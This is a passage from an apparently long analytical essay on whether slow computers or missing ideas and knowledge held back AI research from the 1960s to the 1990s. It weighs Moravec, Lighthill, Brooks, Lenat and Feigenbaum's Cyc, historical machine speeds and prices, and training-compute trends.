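Moravec's entire millionfold increase in computing power would extend a search with 30 options per step by only about four steps. Lighthill reported that the people most involved in theorem proving blamed this combinatorial explosion for "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

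Better ideas help much more than faster computers with this kind of problem. If a programmer finds a reliable way to ignore all but five or six of the 30 options at each step, the program can look twice as far ahead on the same computer. Looking twelve steps ahead instead of six through speed alone would require a computer more than 700 million times as fast.

McCarthy's review of Lighthill's survey was scathing, but it didn't dispute the arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the explosion from the beginning and usually called a device for reducing it a "heuristic". He admitted that some people had been too optimistic for a while about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. Lighthill concluded from these difficulties that a general problem-solving program was as remote as ever, whereas McCarthy saw them as a research problem that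 people had begun to work on.

The combinatorial explosion counts against Moravec's argument only for programs that rely on search. The time his vision operations take grows in proportion to the number of points in the picture, so 16 times as many points take 16 times as long. A computer that is a thousand times faster can process a thousand times as many pictures in the same time. Lighthill himself listed limited computer power among the reasons why robots of the time worked only with table-tops and chessboards. He also noted that Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table, needed a large computer just to hold a slow conversation.

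### What complexity theory settles

Lighthill relied on experience and simple counting. Complexity theorists, who study how much work problems require, have tried to prove that for some problems no clever method exists. Their standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter meets them all. With n letters there are 2^n choices, so a computer a thousand times faster can try every choice for only about ten more letters in the same time.

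In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs exponential time 2^(cn) on its hardest inputs. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from constants and smaller factors, OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2 to the power of n × log log n / √(log n). The exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows, so no fixed c can be right. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm of this kind, which an internal Claude model discovered.

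This result won't make programs on real computers any faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters that the paper's best algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm would ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, which practical programs for such problems already use. When this method reaches a dead end, it finds the combination of choices that caused it and avoids that combination from then on.

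The larger question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, known as P versus NP, is still open. Fortnow believes they can't, but he pointed out in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that an answer might change little in practice. If they can, the algorithm may be too slow to use, and if they can't, existing programs and neural networks may still work well on the problems people care about.

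All these results concern the worst case, the hardest input of each size. A delivery company wants good routes for its own vans, and finding those may be much easier than the worst case. McCarthy made the same point in 2007, observing that people often, though not always, solve problems of this type much faster than the general algorithms guarantee. He thought their success depended on properties of the problems that neither complexity theorists nor AI researchers had identified. Complexity theory therefore doesn't prove that faster hardware was futile, and the refutation of the hypothesis doesn't support Moravec's position either.

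### Brooks's four explanations

By 2001 researchers had much faster computers, and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks still thought something was wrong. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, agreed that a lack of computer power had been part of the problem in AI's early years. But he found that no AI system seemed as present or aware as even a simple animal, and he listed four possible explanations:

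- Researchers had a few parameters wrong.
- Their models were below some threshold of complexity.
- They still lacked computing power.
- Their models left out something fundamental that nobody had yet imagined.

Brooks considered the first two unlikely. He took computing power more seriously because of Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. The machine worked essentially like the versions Kasparov had played in the late 1980s, searching deeply and quickly but without strategic planning. Yet Kasparov said it played as though it had a plan. Brooks accepted that more computing power might transform models of intelligence in the same way. A few extra steps of search seem a small gain by Lighthill's calculation, but they can be enough to beat a world champion.

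Brooks gave most of his attention to the possibility that AI lacked something nobody had yet imagined. He compared AI to a simulation of falling and colliding objects whose programmers had forgotten about mass. The objects would fall correctly, and the mistake would show only when they collided. The missing ingredient might be an unknown property of living matter, he wrote, or something less exotic that he called "new mathematics". He suspected that scientists who had never heard of computation would have to reinvent the concept before they could explain a computer they had found. Vision might depend on some equally ordinary principle that nobody had thought of.

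Brooks never formally chose among the four, but what he did next suggests which he favoured. In *Beyond Computation* (2002), he said he had stopped building humanoid robots in 2001 to study the difference between living and non-living matter.

Later results weakened one of Brooks's reasons for dismissing wrong parameters as the explanation. He doubted, for example, that neural networks would work better with five layers of artificial neurons than with the three that were then standard, because somebody would surely have stumbled on such an improvement already. In the 2010s, networks with more layers learned to recognise objects in photographs, one of the abilities that Brooks thought might have to wait for the new principle. He had assumed that researchers were able to try the alternatives, but larger networks take more computation to train. When researchers lack the computing power to show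 that an idea works, they will think they need new ideas.

The new mathematics didn't come first, either. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity in December 2026 that "we have no real idea of why neural nets have the power they do". McCarthy had expected that programmers would have to understand intellectual mechanisms before they could build them, but this turned out to be wrong for recognising objects. Somebody still had to invent the methods for training the networks, so this is stronger evidence against needing a theory of intelligence than against needing ideas.

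## The reply that knowledge was missing

McCarthy thought AI lacked ideas about representation and reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought researchers already understood reasoning well enough but their programs contained too little knowledge. His main evidence was Dendral, a program he began in the 1960s with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others. It worked out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements.

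Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, gave the example of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom. Each time Dendral's builders added knowledge, the program had fewer structures to consider:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| How atoms can link up in space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each kind of atom forms | 14,715,814 |
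| Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrum | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) measurement | 1 |

They wrote that somebody who wanted to speed up a blind search 43 million times could perhaps do it by 1995 with 43 million processors, but could already have asked chemists in 1965 how they avoid the search.

The table makes knowledge look slightly more important than it was. The last row shows by far the largest proportional cut, from about a million structures to one, but its rules are useless without an NMR measurement, so the instrument accounts for part of that cut. A faster computer would still have needed the rules, because without them it could not have interpreted the measurement and compared a million structures with it.

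### Rules, and a car with measles

Dendral became a model for expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applies the rules. Suppose a program for skin diseases contains these two:

- If the patient has reddish spots and is under 15, suspect measles.
- If you suspect measles, keep the patient away from other children.

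An engine that chains backward starts with a question, such as whether to keep the patient away from other children. It finds the second rule, which depends on whether to suspect measles, and then the first rule, so it asks the user about spots and age. An engine that chains forward starts with the facts and applies every rule whose conditions hold, until it reaches no new conclusions. Mycin, a medical program, chained backward, while R1, which the computer maker DEC had used since 1981, chained forward.

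Both engines were simple, and Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that the systems' performance came mostly from their rules. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence in many useful tasks. If checking a rule takes 1,000 instructions, a 1-MIPS computer can check 1,000 rules in a second. People who built such systems had little reason to share Moravec's frustration with slow machines.

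Expert systems had a different problem, which researchers called brittleness. If a user describes a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body, a medical diagnosis program will diagnose measles and advise keeping the car away from children. This happens because its rules for diagnosing measles and isolating patients don't include the fact that cars don't catch diseases.

### What Lenat and Feigenbaum claimed

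Their paper rests on three hypotheses:

- The Knowledge Principle: a program performs a task at a high level of competence mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task, including facts, methods and rules of thumb.
- The Breadth Hypothesis: in unexpected situations, intelligent performance often requires falling back on more and more general knowledge, or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields.
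- The Empirical Inquiry Hypothesis: people understand intelligence so poorly that the best way to study it is to write programs that can surprise their authors, and run them.

They considered the evidence overwhelming for the first and third, and strong for the second. They also proposed, contrary to McCarthy, that intelligence needs no undiscovered, sophisticated reasoning method. But they counted reasoning strategies as knowledge, so they could say that knowledge had been missing even if somebody discovered an essential new way of reasoning.

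Like Lighthill, they argued that faster machines do little to offset the exponential growth of a search, and they added that knowledge may reduce the exponent. They made an exception for tasks with a fixed target, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech in real time, where they wrote that a large enough speed-up "really could solve the problem".

Lenat also had evidence from his own programs. AM applied a few hundred rules of thumb to about 100 simple mathematical concepts to find new ones. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Lenat had expected processor time to be Eurisko's eventual limit, which gives some weight to his conclusion that it lacked the ordinary knowledge people share. But this was one researcher's interpretation of his own program, and testing it would require supplying the missing knowledge.

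### How much common sense there is

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, argued in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) that this missing knowledge was much more extensive than an expert's. He recalled a program James Slagle wrote in 1961 that got an A on an MIT calculus exam and needed only about a hundred facts, most of them simple rules of algebra. Researchers took until about 1970 to build a robot program that could see and stack children's blocks. A child who builds a house from blocks has to combine knowledge of shape, space, time, support, balance and much else, whereas an expert can sometimes manage with knowledge that is deep but narrow.

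Moravec also observed that adult subjects are easier for machines than things children can do, but he blamed slow computers. Minsky's example can't show which of them was right, because stacking blocks takes both knowledge of how blocks behave and vision, which needs a lot of computation.

According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, Minsky estimated that people add four entries an hour to long-term memory from birth to adulthood. They counted 200,000 hours up to age 21, which gives 800,000 entries. Lenat's group got 900,000 by multiplying 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. A Japanese dictionary project allowed one concept for each of 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Lenat and Feigenbaum took these as three independent estimates of about a million. But each depends on a number that was more or less a guess. If Minsky had said 40 entries an hour, his total would have been eight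 million. Lenat and Feigenbaum also knew that counting the brain's connections, or the detail in mental images, gives far larger totals, but they thought it unclear what those totals meant.

### Cyc as the test

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to supply the missing knowledge, at a research consortium that American companies had formed partly in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes a plan to encode a one-volume encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and his colleagues expected each person to encode one paragraph a day, so the work would take about 150 person-years, spread over a decade.

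The staff also had to encode what the encyclopedia left out. One of their test passages ran "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader knows at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To draw those conclusions, Cyc needed rules, for example that people live for a single continuous stretch of time, that they react only to events they know about, and that news of famous people travels. Lenat (1995) gave other examples of facts too obvious to print, including that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

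Lenat and Feigenbaum expected three stages. People would enter knowledge by hand for about a decade, until the program had enough knowledge to learn faster by reading. After another decade or so of reading, it would reach the limits of human knowledge and continue learning through its own research. They thought hand entry had to come first because a program with little knowledge learns slowly.

Cyc held about a million assertions in 1994 and about 24.5 million in 2017. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, put the total at tens of millions and the effort at 2,000 person-years over four decades. That effort was more than ten times the original estimate. Cyc's size can't be compared directly with the original plan, which counted concepts, because each concept could carry many assertions.

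By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc could do some impressive things. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it looked for chains of causes that might explain why patients with a certain mutation had a certain disease. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to interference with bone and then to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in their database. For each answer, Cyc could list every rule it had used and the rule's source.

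But Cyc never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. Lenat and his co-author, the psychologist Gary Marcus, admitted that its knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, and that it handled ordinary language less well than ChatGPT. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Few outsiders built on it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) attributes this partly to Lenat's company, Cycorp, keeping the system closed. Marcus was kinder in his obituary of Lenat, *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, where he wrote that somebody still had to achieve what Lenat had attempted.

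Cyc also ran into the combinatorial explosion. Its most general reasoning program could in principle tackle any question, but more than a million queries in a row ran out of time. These failures had gone on for decades, while computers became thousands of times faster. Around 2013 Lenat's team switched the program off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. By then Cyc relied on specialised reasoners, which numbered over 1,100 by 2023. One of them stored chains of locations in advance to look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Lighthill's arithmetic held up well for general reasoning of the kind Cyc had abandoned.

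Cyc is therefore poor evidence that faster computers alone would have rescued symbolic AI, or that a million common-sense concepts would have, at least in a form people can type in.

### Hanson's objection

Moravec argued in 1998 that progress in AI had followed hardware, citing chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they looked limited by processor speed, and had chosen fields that seemed limited by knowledge instead. If so, progress in Moravec's examples doesn't show that a lack of computing power held back AI as a whole.

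The objection is sound, and earlier evidence supports Hanson's account of what the researchers believed. Lenat and Feigenbaum had named chess and real-time speech as exceptions eleven years before. Moravec's examples support the bottleneck claim for the fields they come from, but they don't show whether faster machines would have helped a program understand a newspaper.

Moravec answered that intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" (a teraop is a trillion operations a second). He therefore partly agreed with those who said knowledge was missing. Hanson then asked whether AI would still improve as fast as hardware if somebody had to acquire all those terabytes. Moravec didn't answer directly, but said that bigger systems would need far more experiments and data gathering than anyone had yet done. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would provide them.

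If Moravec was right about the terabytes, people could never have typed them in. Cyc took 2,000 person-years of work, which produced three gigabytes if it held 30 million assertions of 100 bytes each. At that rate, one terabyte would take more than 600,000 person-years.

### Knowledge from text

Language models acquired broad knowledge without anyone entering it by hand. A language model is a neural network that learns by guessing the next word in existing text. By practicing on phrases such as "she let go of the apple and it", the network learns grammar and also many facts about apples. Cyc contained the fact that a dropped apple falls, as MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) noted, but its builders had entered it by hand.

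Lenat and Marcus objected that people rarely write down common sense. For example, nobody writes that people believe cats can breathe, and when Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT whether Vladimir Putin believes it, the answer was wrong. They tested a 2023 chatbot, and newer models are far more capable. They also overlooked that Cyc's own staff found unstated facts by studying what writers took for granted. A writer who says a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet" relies on readers to know that the head is the horse's. If the word were "roof" instead, readers would know that the roof is the barn's. A network that predicts such sentences can learn the same facts from them.

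One of Lenat's own experiments supports the same conclusion. His team asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate an English question into Cyc's logical language. The translation had serious mistakes, such as a date touching a blue object. But at first glance it was close enough to amaze the team, and they proposed using language models to help Cyc read.

Learning from text took far more computation than a 1980s laboratory could do. Suppose a small language model has a billion adjustable numbers and trains on ten billion words. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per number per word, or 6 × 10^19 operations. A computer that did a million operations a second would need about two million years. With Moravec's millionfold increase, it would need about two years. The laboratory would also have lacked the text. If the articles in Lenat's encyclopedia averaged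 100 words, it held about three million words, and the model would need more than 3,000 times as many.

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain wishes of their colleagues. They were right that programs lacked knowledge, and probably right that entering it by hand was the fastest way to supply it in the 1980s, but one reason for both was that computers were too slow for the alternative.

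Language models loosely support the Knowledge Principle and the Breadth Hypothesis, since much of their usefulness comes from how much they have learned. They are evidence against the same paper's claims that much of a program's knowledge has to be explicit and that people must enter a large store of it before learning becomes effective. They also partly answer Hanson, because understanding language was one of the tasks that Lenat and Feigenbaum thought limited by knowledge. Faster computers did help with that task, once people had digitized enough text and researchers had worked out how to train networks on it.

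## Whether AI research computers really stayed near one MIPS

By Moravec's account, the price of an AI machine fell from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 in the late 1980s, while its speed stayed near 1 MIPS. Then prices stopped falling and speeds rose quickly. Personal computers provided 10 MIPS by 1993, 30 by 1995 and over 100 in 1997. Readers can check whether speeds really stayed near 1 MIPS against old price lists and speed tests, without first deciding whether AI lacked ideas or knowledge.

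Moravec named the machines he had in mind, and McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists most of them on a scale that rates the VAX-11/780 at exactly 1 MIPS. The prices below are McCallum's, except those for the PDP-6 and the Sun-3, which are Moravec's.

| Machine | Year | Price | MIPS, by Moravec | MIPS, by McCallum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1956 | $1.7 million | "a good fraction" of 1 | 0.006 |
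| PDP-1 | 1960 | $540,000 | "a good fraction" of 1 | 0.003 |
| PDP-6 | 1964 | a few million dollars | "a good fraction" of 1 | – |
| PDP-10 (KA10 model) | 1968 | $500,000 | just under 1 | 0.20 |
| PDP-10 (KI10 model) | 1972 | $750,000 | just under 1 | 0.60 |
| PDP-10 (KL10 model) | 1975 | $900,000 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1979 | $500,000 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sun-3 | mid-1980s | $10,000 | 1 | – |

Moravec and McCallum agree about the KL10 and the VAX, but not about earlier machines. Moravec put the PDP-10s of the 1970s at just under 1 MIPS, while McCallum gives the KA10, the original model, 0.2. McCarthy's figures from 1976 are closer to McCallum's. He expected a KL10 to finish in 32,000 seconds a job that took 160,000 on a KA10, so if the KL10 ran at 1.5 MIPS, the KA10 ran at about 0.3. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the KA10 ran roughly a million instructions a second, but he called the power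 he calculated from this an extreme upper bound.

The disagreement is much larger for the machines of around 1960. McCallum rates the PDP-1 at 0.003 MIPS, mainly on the basis of a 1966 survey, and this may be too low. He also lists its addition time as ten microseconds, which gives 100,000 additions a second, or 0.1 MIPS. (Those were additions of 18-bit numbers, half as long as the numbers a PDP-10 handled.) Speed therefore grew by either measure from the PDP-1 to the KL10, about 15-fold by addition times and about 470-fold by McCallum's ratings.

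A 470-fold gain in 15 years is a factor of ten every five or six years. That is close to the rate Moravec gave in 1976, when he complained that computers had improved tenfold every five years and AI had little to show for it. He was writing about computers in general, but he didn't say that AI laboratories had missed out on the improvement. His 1998 account suits his theory better, because computers that got no faster would explain AI's lack of progress. If the machines of 1975 were dozens or hundreds of times faster than those of 1960, a lack of computing power can explain the meagre results of those years only if the faster machines were still far too slow for AI, which was Moravec's view in 1976.

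### A freeze of about ten years

The evidence for a freeze is much better after 1975. Gabriel, in *Performance and Evaluation of LISP Systems*, reported on a study that he ran at Stanford from February 1981 to October 1984. He compared computers on Lisp, the language in which most American AI researchers wrote their programs. One of his tests does almost nothing except compare numbers, subtract one and call itself, 63,609 times in all. *Takeuchi function of various types* (1984), a file of results from that period, includes these best times:

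| Machine | Seconds | Speed, with the VAX as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Xerox Dolphin | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| MIT CADR, an early Lisp machine | 3.1 | 0.35 |
| Sun-1 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Symbolics 3600, a later Lisp machine | 0.59 | 1.9 |
| PDP-10 (KL10) | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Xerox Dorado | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| S-1 Mark IIA | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Cray-1 | 0.048 | 23 |

Lisp machines were personal computers designed to run Lisp. Apart from the S-1 and the Cray, which few AI researchers could use, every machine here runs at between 0.3 and 2.1 times the speed of a VAX. A researcher who switched from a KL10 to a VAX or an early Sun lost speed. Moravec was right about these years, and picking different machines would not change the result much.

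This is a tiny test, though. In a message preserved in *Takeuchi function of various types*, Daniel Weinreb of MIT said that people generally thought it worthless because it exercised so few features, although he believed it had some value. The results also depended heavily on software. The VAX-11/780's slowest time in the file, 27.6 seconds, was 25 times its fastest and came from a version that used general-purpose arithmetic and a slow kind of function call meant for debugging. The S-1 went from 0.58 to 0.30 seconds between November 1983 and March 1984, presumably because somebody improved its Lisp.

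Even the ranking of the machines depends on the software. *Best times for each machine/dialect* (1982), an earlier version of the list, also gives the average of all the times for each machine, which is 5.8 seconds for the VAX and 3.1 for the CADR. The CADR is nearly twice as fast as the VAX by that average, but only about a third as fast when both run their best Lisp.

The freeze also ended earlier than Moravec's date of 1990. Moravec wrote in the same paper that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS "at the close of the 1980s". In his exchange with Hanson, he recalled that he had a 20-MIPS Sun workstation, the Sparc-2, on his desk in 1992. If general computing power doubled every 18 months in the 1980s, as he estimated, counting back from these speeds gives 1 MIPS in about 1985, roughly when the 1-MIPS Sun-3 appeared. So for researchers who kept buying the latest workstation, normal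 growth resumed in the mid-1980s.

Moravec's figure of 10 MIPS for personal computers in 1993 also looks low. The *specmark table* lists scores on SPEC92, a set of test programs on which the VAX-11/780 scores 1, and Moravec counted one point as 1 MIPS. In 1993 Compaq's personal computers scored from 14, for a slow Intel 486 model, to 65, for a Pentium. Moravec may have been thinking of older computers that were still in use. Speeds stayed near 1 MIPS from about 1975 until sometime between 1985 and 1990, which is ten to fifteen years rather than thirty.

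### One machine, one user, one laboratory

All these figures are for a whole machine, but in the 1970s hardly anybody had one to themselves. Under time-sharing, a computer switches between its users many times a second, so each seems to have it alone but gets only part of its power. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, names McCarthy, who thought that computers were fast enough, as one of the main inventors of time-sharing.

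Moravec estimated that each user got about a tenth of a shared machine, which would give a KL10 user about 0.15 MIPS. By that estimate, a Sun-3 gave its user about seven times as much computing power, even though it was slower than a KL10. The advantage shrank at night, when a user might have the big computer almost to himself, as Moravec did for his experiments with the Stanford Cart.

Weinreb's message of November 1981 describes a measurement that supports this. Larry Masinter, who was speeding up the Dolphin's software, had timed a large AI program on that personal machine and on a time-shared DEC-20, a computer of the PDP-10 family. He measured elapsed time rather than processor time. The Dolphin matched the DEC-20 when the larger machine's load average was 1.5, meaning that an average of one and a half programs needed its processor at once. If six programs needed it, each would get roughly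 a quarter as much processor time, and the Dolphin would be about four times faster. Weinreb thought this test far more significant than anything else he had seen, because it used a real program and measured how long people had to wait.

Moravec's estimate of a tenfold loss from high-level languages was too pessimistic for the best software of the early 1980s. In *Takeuchi function of various types*, hand-written machine code took 0.26 seconds on Stanford's KL10, and the best Lisp version took 0.56 seconds, about twice as long. But another Lisp on the same model of computer took 13.3 seconds, so a researcher with the wrong software could lose a factor of about fifty.

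Laboratories gained much more computing power than individual users did. At the end of the 1980s, the brochure of Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL) listed 34 Texas Instruments Explorer Lisp machines, 2 Symbolics machines, 3 Suns, 4 NeXT computers and 80 Apple Macintoshes. If each of these 123 computers provided about 1 MIPS, KSL had some 80 times the power of a KL10, though it couldn't easily use all that power for one program.

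How much AI's computing power grew therefore depends on what we count:

| What is counted | Mid-1970s | End of the 1980s | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard laboratory machine | 1.5 MIPS | 1 MIPS or a few | little or none |
| One user's share | 0.15 MIPS | 1 MIPS or a few | sevenfold or more |
| All the machines of a large laboratory | 1.5 MIPS | over 100 MIPS | about eightyfold |
| The fastest computers anywhere | 14 MIPS | 1,000 MIPS | about seventyfold |

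The third row is based on the assumption that the laboratory had one main computer in the 1970s. The last row starts with McCallum's rating of the CDC 7600, a 1969 supercomputer, and ends with Moravec's figure of a billion calculations a second for supercomputers in 1990.

Moravec's explanation for the freeze allows for most of this, because he said laboratories took the gains as more machines. But his chart shows only the first row. The second row, which did grow, matters more to somebody who develops a program by repeatedly changing and trying it. A program that needs a lot of power at once, such as one that steers a robot, depends on the first row, or on the last if somebody will pay.

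### The faster machines

In 1998, Hanson asked whether Moravec thought progress depended on the computer of the median researcher or on the fastest one available to anybody in AI. If it depended on the fastest, Moravec would have to show what that computer was between 1960 and 1990, and Hanson believed that AI researchers had used Connection Machines before 1990. Moravec replied that only a few exceptional areas had supercomputer power. He said there were only a handful of supercomputers, and almost all of them were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Chess programmers were among the few who got time on them.

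For Lisp programs the loss was smaller than it looks. McCallum rates the Cray-1 of 1978 at 86 MIPS, nearly 60 times a KL10, but it was only 12 times as fast in the Lisp test. Its designers had built it to process long columns of numbers, and the test contains none. The Cray cost $8 million, as much as nine KL10s. An agency that wanted to run Lisp programs would have got about the same work from the nine KL10s, and could have given them to nine laboratories. Vision researchers, whose programs do process long columns of numbers, would have gained more from the Cray.

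The military agencies that funded AI research also paid for some faster machines. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) of the US Defense Department funded ILLIAC IV, a computer with 64 processors working in step, which NASA operated in California in the 1970s. In 1976 Moravec counted it among the "current lackluster multiprocessors" and thought it too specialised to attract many programmers. The US Navy funded the S-1, a project of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The S-1 ran the Lisp test only about twice as fast as a KL10, so it did little to end the stagnation in computing speed for Lisp programmers.

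Warp is a more serious exception. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it in the mid-1980s as a row of ten processors that could together do up to 100 million floating-point operations a second. They used it for robot-vehicle vision and for experiments with neural networks. Programs rarely reach a machine's peak speed, but even a tenth of Warp's peak would have been much faster than a Sun-3. At least one AI laboratory, at Moravec's own university, was therefore no longer limited to about one MIPS several years before 1990.

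Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, and several AI laboratories received a version of the second model, the CM-2, with 4,096 tiny processors linked in a grid. Such a machine is good at problems in which each point of a grid depends only on its neighbours, such as how heat spreads through a metal plate. Moravec spent a sabbatical at the company in 1992 and tried to adapt his robot mapping program to a CM-2. The program had to line up two separate grids repeatedly, each time in a different position, and the processors spent most of their time sending data to one another.

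He told Hanson that he tried about half a dozen arrangements and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, or a hundredth of a MIPS per processor. Two Sparc-2s like the one on his desk would have done as well, at a lower price and with ordinary programming. He said that others had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. He thought its successor, the CM-5, would have been more useful, but the smallest version cost a few million dollars, and he knew of no AI project that could afford one.

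One roboticist's trouble with one program is weak evidence about the machine, and 1992 was late to try it. Moravec had a more general reason to distrust special hardware. He said that researchers who built cheap supercomputers for vision always needed about five years to get the hardware and compilers working well enough for vision work. If ordinary computers doubled in power every 18 months, they became ten times faster in those five years, so a special machine had to start out more than ten times faster to be worthwhile. Some had that lead on paper, but his experience suggests that we should judge machines by the performance programs achieved on them. By that measure, the exceptions before 1990 look modest outside chess and number-heavy work such as vision.

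### Where the money went

Moravec blamed the freeze mainly on shrinking budgets, and Skinner broadly supports his account. She compares ARPA's spending after 1961 to a comedy scene where somebody opens a door and a flood rushes in. In the 1970s, after the defeat in Vietnam, doubts about defence spending made money for AI research scarcer. But she also calls this period immensely fruitful for the field, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI stagnated.

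The prices in Moravec's story are harder to believe. He said that AI had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, but in the 1998 paper he wrote that the laboratories had already switched to machines costing a few million by then. Inflation probably explains some of the confusion. In the caption to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of his chart, he writes of "the equivalent of millions of dollars" per computer in 1960, so he may have been using modern dollars. Consumer prices in the United States rose about sixfold between 1956 and 1998, so the $1.7 million IBM 704 would have cost about $10 million in 1998 dollars.

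Adjusting for inflation does not correct the rest of the series. McCallum lists a new PDP-1 at $540,000 in 1960 and a new KL10 at $900,000 in 1975. Consumer prices rose by about 80 per cent between those years, so the two machines cost nearly the same in real terms. The VAX-11/780 still cost $500,000 in 1979, five times what Moravec says VAXes cost, although he may have been thinking of a smaller model. The steep fall in the price of an AI computer seems to have come mostly in the 1980s, with workstations.

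These are prices of new machines, however, which a laboratory without money couldn't buy. Moravec recalled that the main research centres became shabby in the 1970s and made do with ageing equipment. Stanford's AI laboratory got its KL10 only in the late 1970s, as a gift from the manufacturer, because the laboratory had contributed to the design. A laboratory that kept a KA10 for most of the decade was stuck at perhaps 0.2 or 0.3 MIPS, while machines five to seven times faster were on sale. In that sense, lack of money kept AI machines slow in the 1970s, much as Moravec said.

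The 1980s were different, because from 1983 to 1993 DARPA (formerly ARPA) spent about $1 billion on faster computers and AI through its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency wanted to show results in military applications, including a self-driving vehicle. Moravec told Hanson that pooling "the few millions" spent on AI over decades wouldn't have bought a serious supercomputer. That can't be right for the 1980s, when one per cent of the initiative's budget would have paid for a Cray-1 at its 1978 price, though not for years of upkeep.

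Not all of the billion dollars was available to AI laboratories, because much of it went into chips and new kinds of computer. DARPA supported both Warp and the Connection Machine. Moravec also wrote that the number of AI groups had grown by the early 1980s, so each had only a modest amount to spend on computers. But DARPA was spending heavily on experimental parallel machines, so it wasn't neglecting hardware. AI researchers stayed near 1 MIPS in those years largely because DARPA funded designs that took time to become usable, and because the researchers liked having their own workstations.

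### What training compute shows before 2010

A different measurement seems to refute the claim that computing power for AI research stayed frozen. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of well-known learning systems since 1952. To be included, a system had to learn, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example through more than 1,000 citations. Before 2010, training compute rose from about 3 × 10^4 to about 2 × 10^14 FLOP, doubling every 21 months. At that pace it would have grown about 120,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, which is almost exactly Moravec's figure for the growth of computing in general, growth he said AI had not shared.

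The trend rests on only 19 systems in 58 years, or about one every three years. The 95 per cent interval for the doubling time is 17 to 29 months, so training compute could have grown anywhere from 5,000-fold to more than two million-fold over Moravec's thirty years. Sevilla and colleagues expect a larger sample to give a slightly longer doubling time, because it would add many recent low-budget experiments but few old ones, which are harder to find. They found a similar pace when they looked only at the ten systems before 2010 that set a new record for training compute.

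Even if the trend is exactly right, computers could have stayed at 1 MIPS throughout, because training compute is speed multiplied by time and researchers could have run their programs for longer. On the trend line, a typical system of 1960 needed about 700,000 FLOP, which a 1-MIPS computer would finish in less than a second at one operation per instruction. A typical system of 1990 needed about 8 × 10^10 FLOP, which would take the same computer 22 hours, or nine days if each operation took ten instructions. Moravec himself ran learning programs for weeks on a few dozen workstations at once while their users were away.

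The data don't confirm the freeze claim either. Most AI laboratories of the period wrote symbolic programs, which have no training compute to measure. Sevilla and colleagues also counted only the final training run of each system, because papers often don't report the others. A slow computer limits the earlier trial runs most, since a researcher who has to wait a day for each result can try only a few hundred ideas a year. After 1990, researchers were much less able to make up for slow machines by waiting longer. The 2 × 10^14 FLOP at the end of the trend would have taken a 1-MIPS computer more than six years.

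## Faster machines or more researchers: what sets the pace of research

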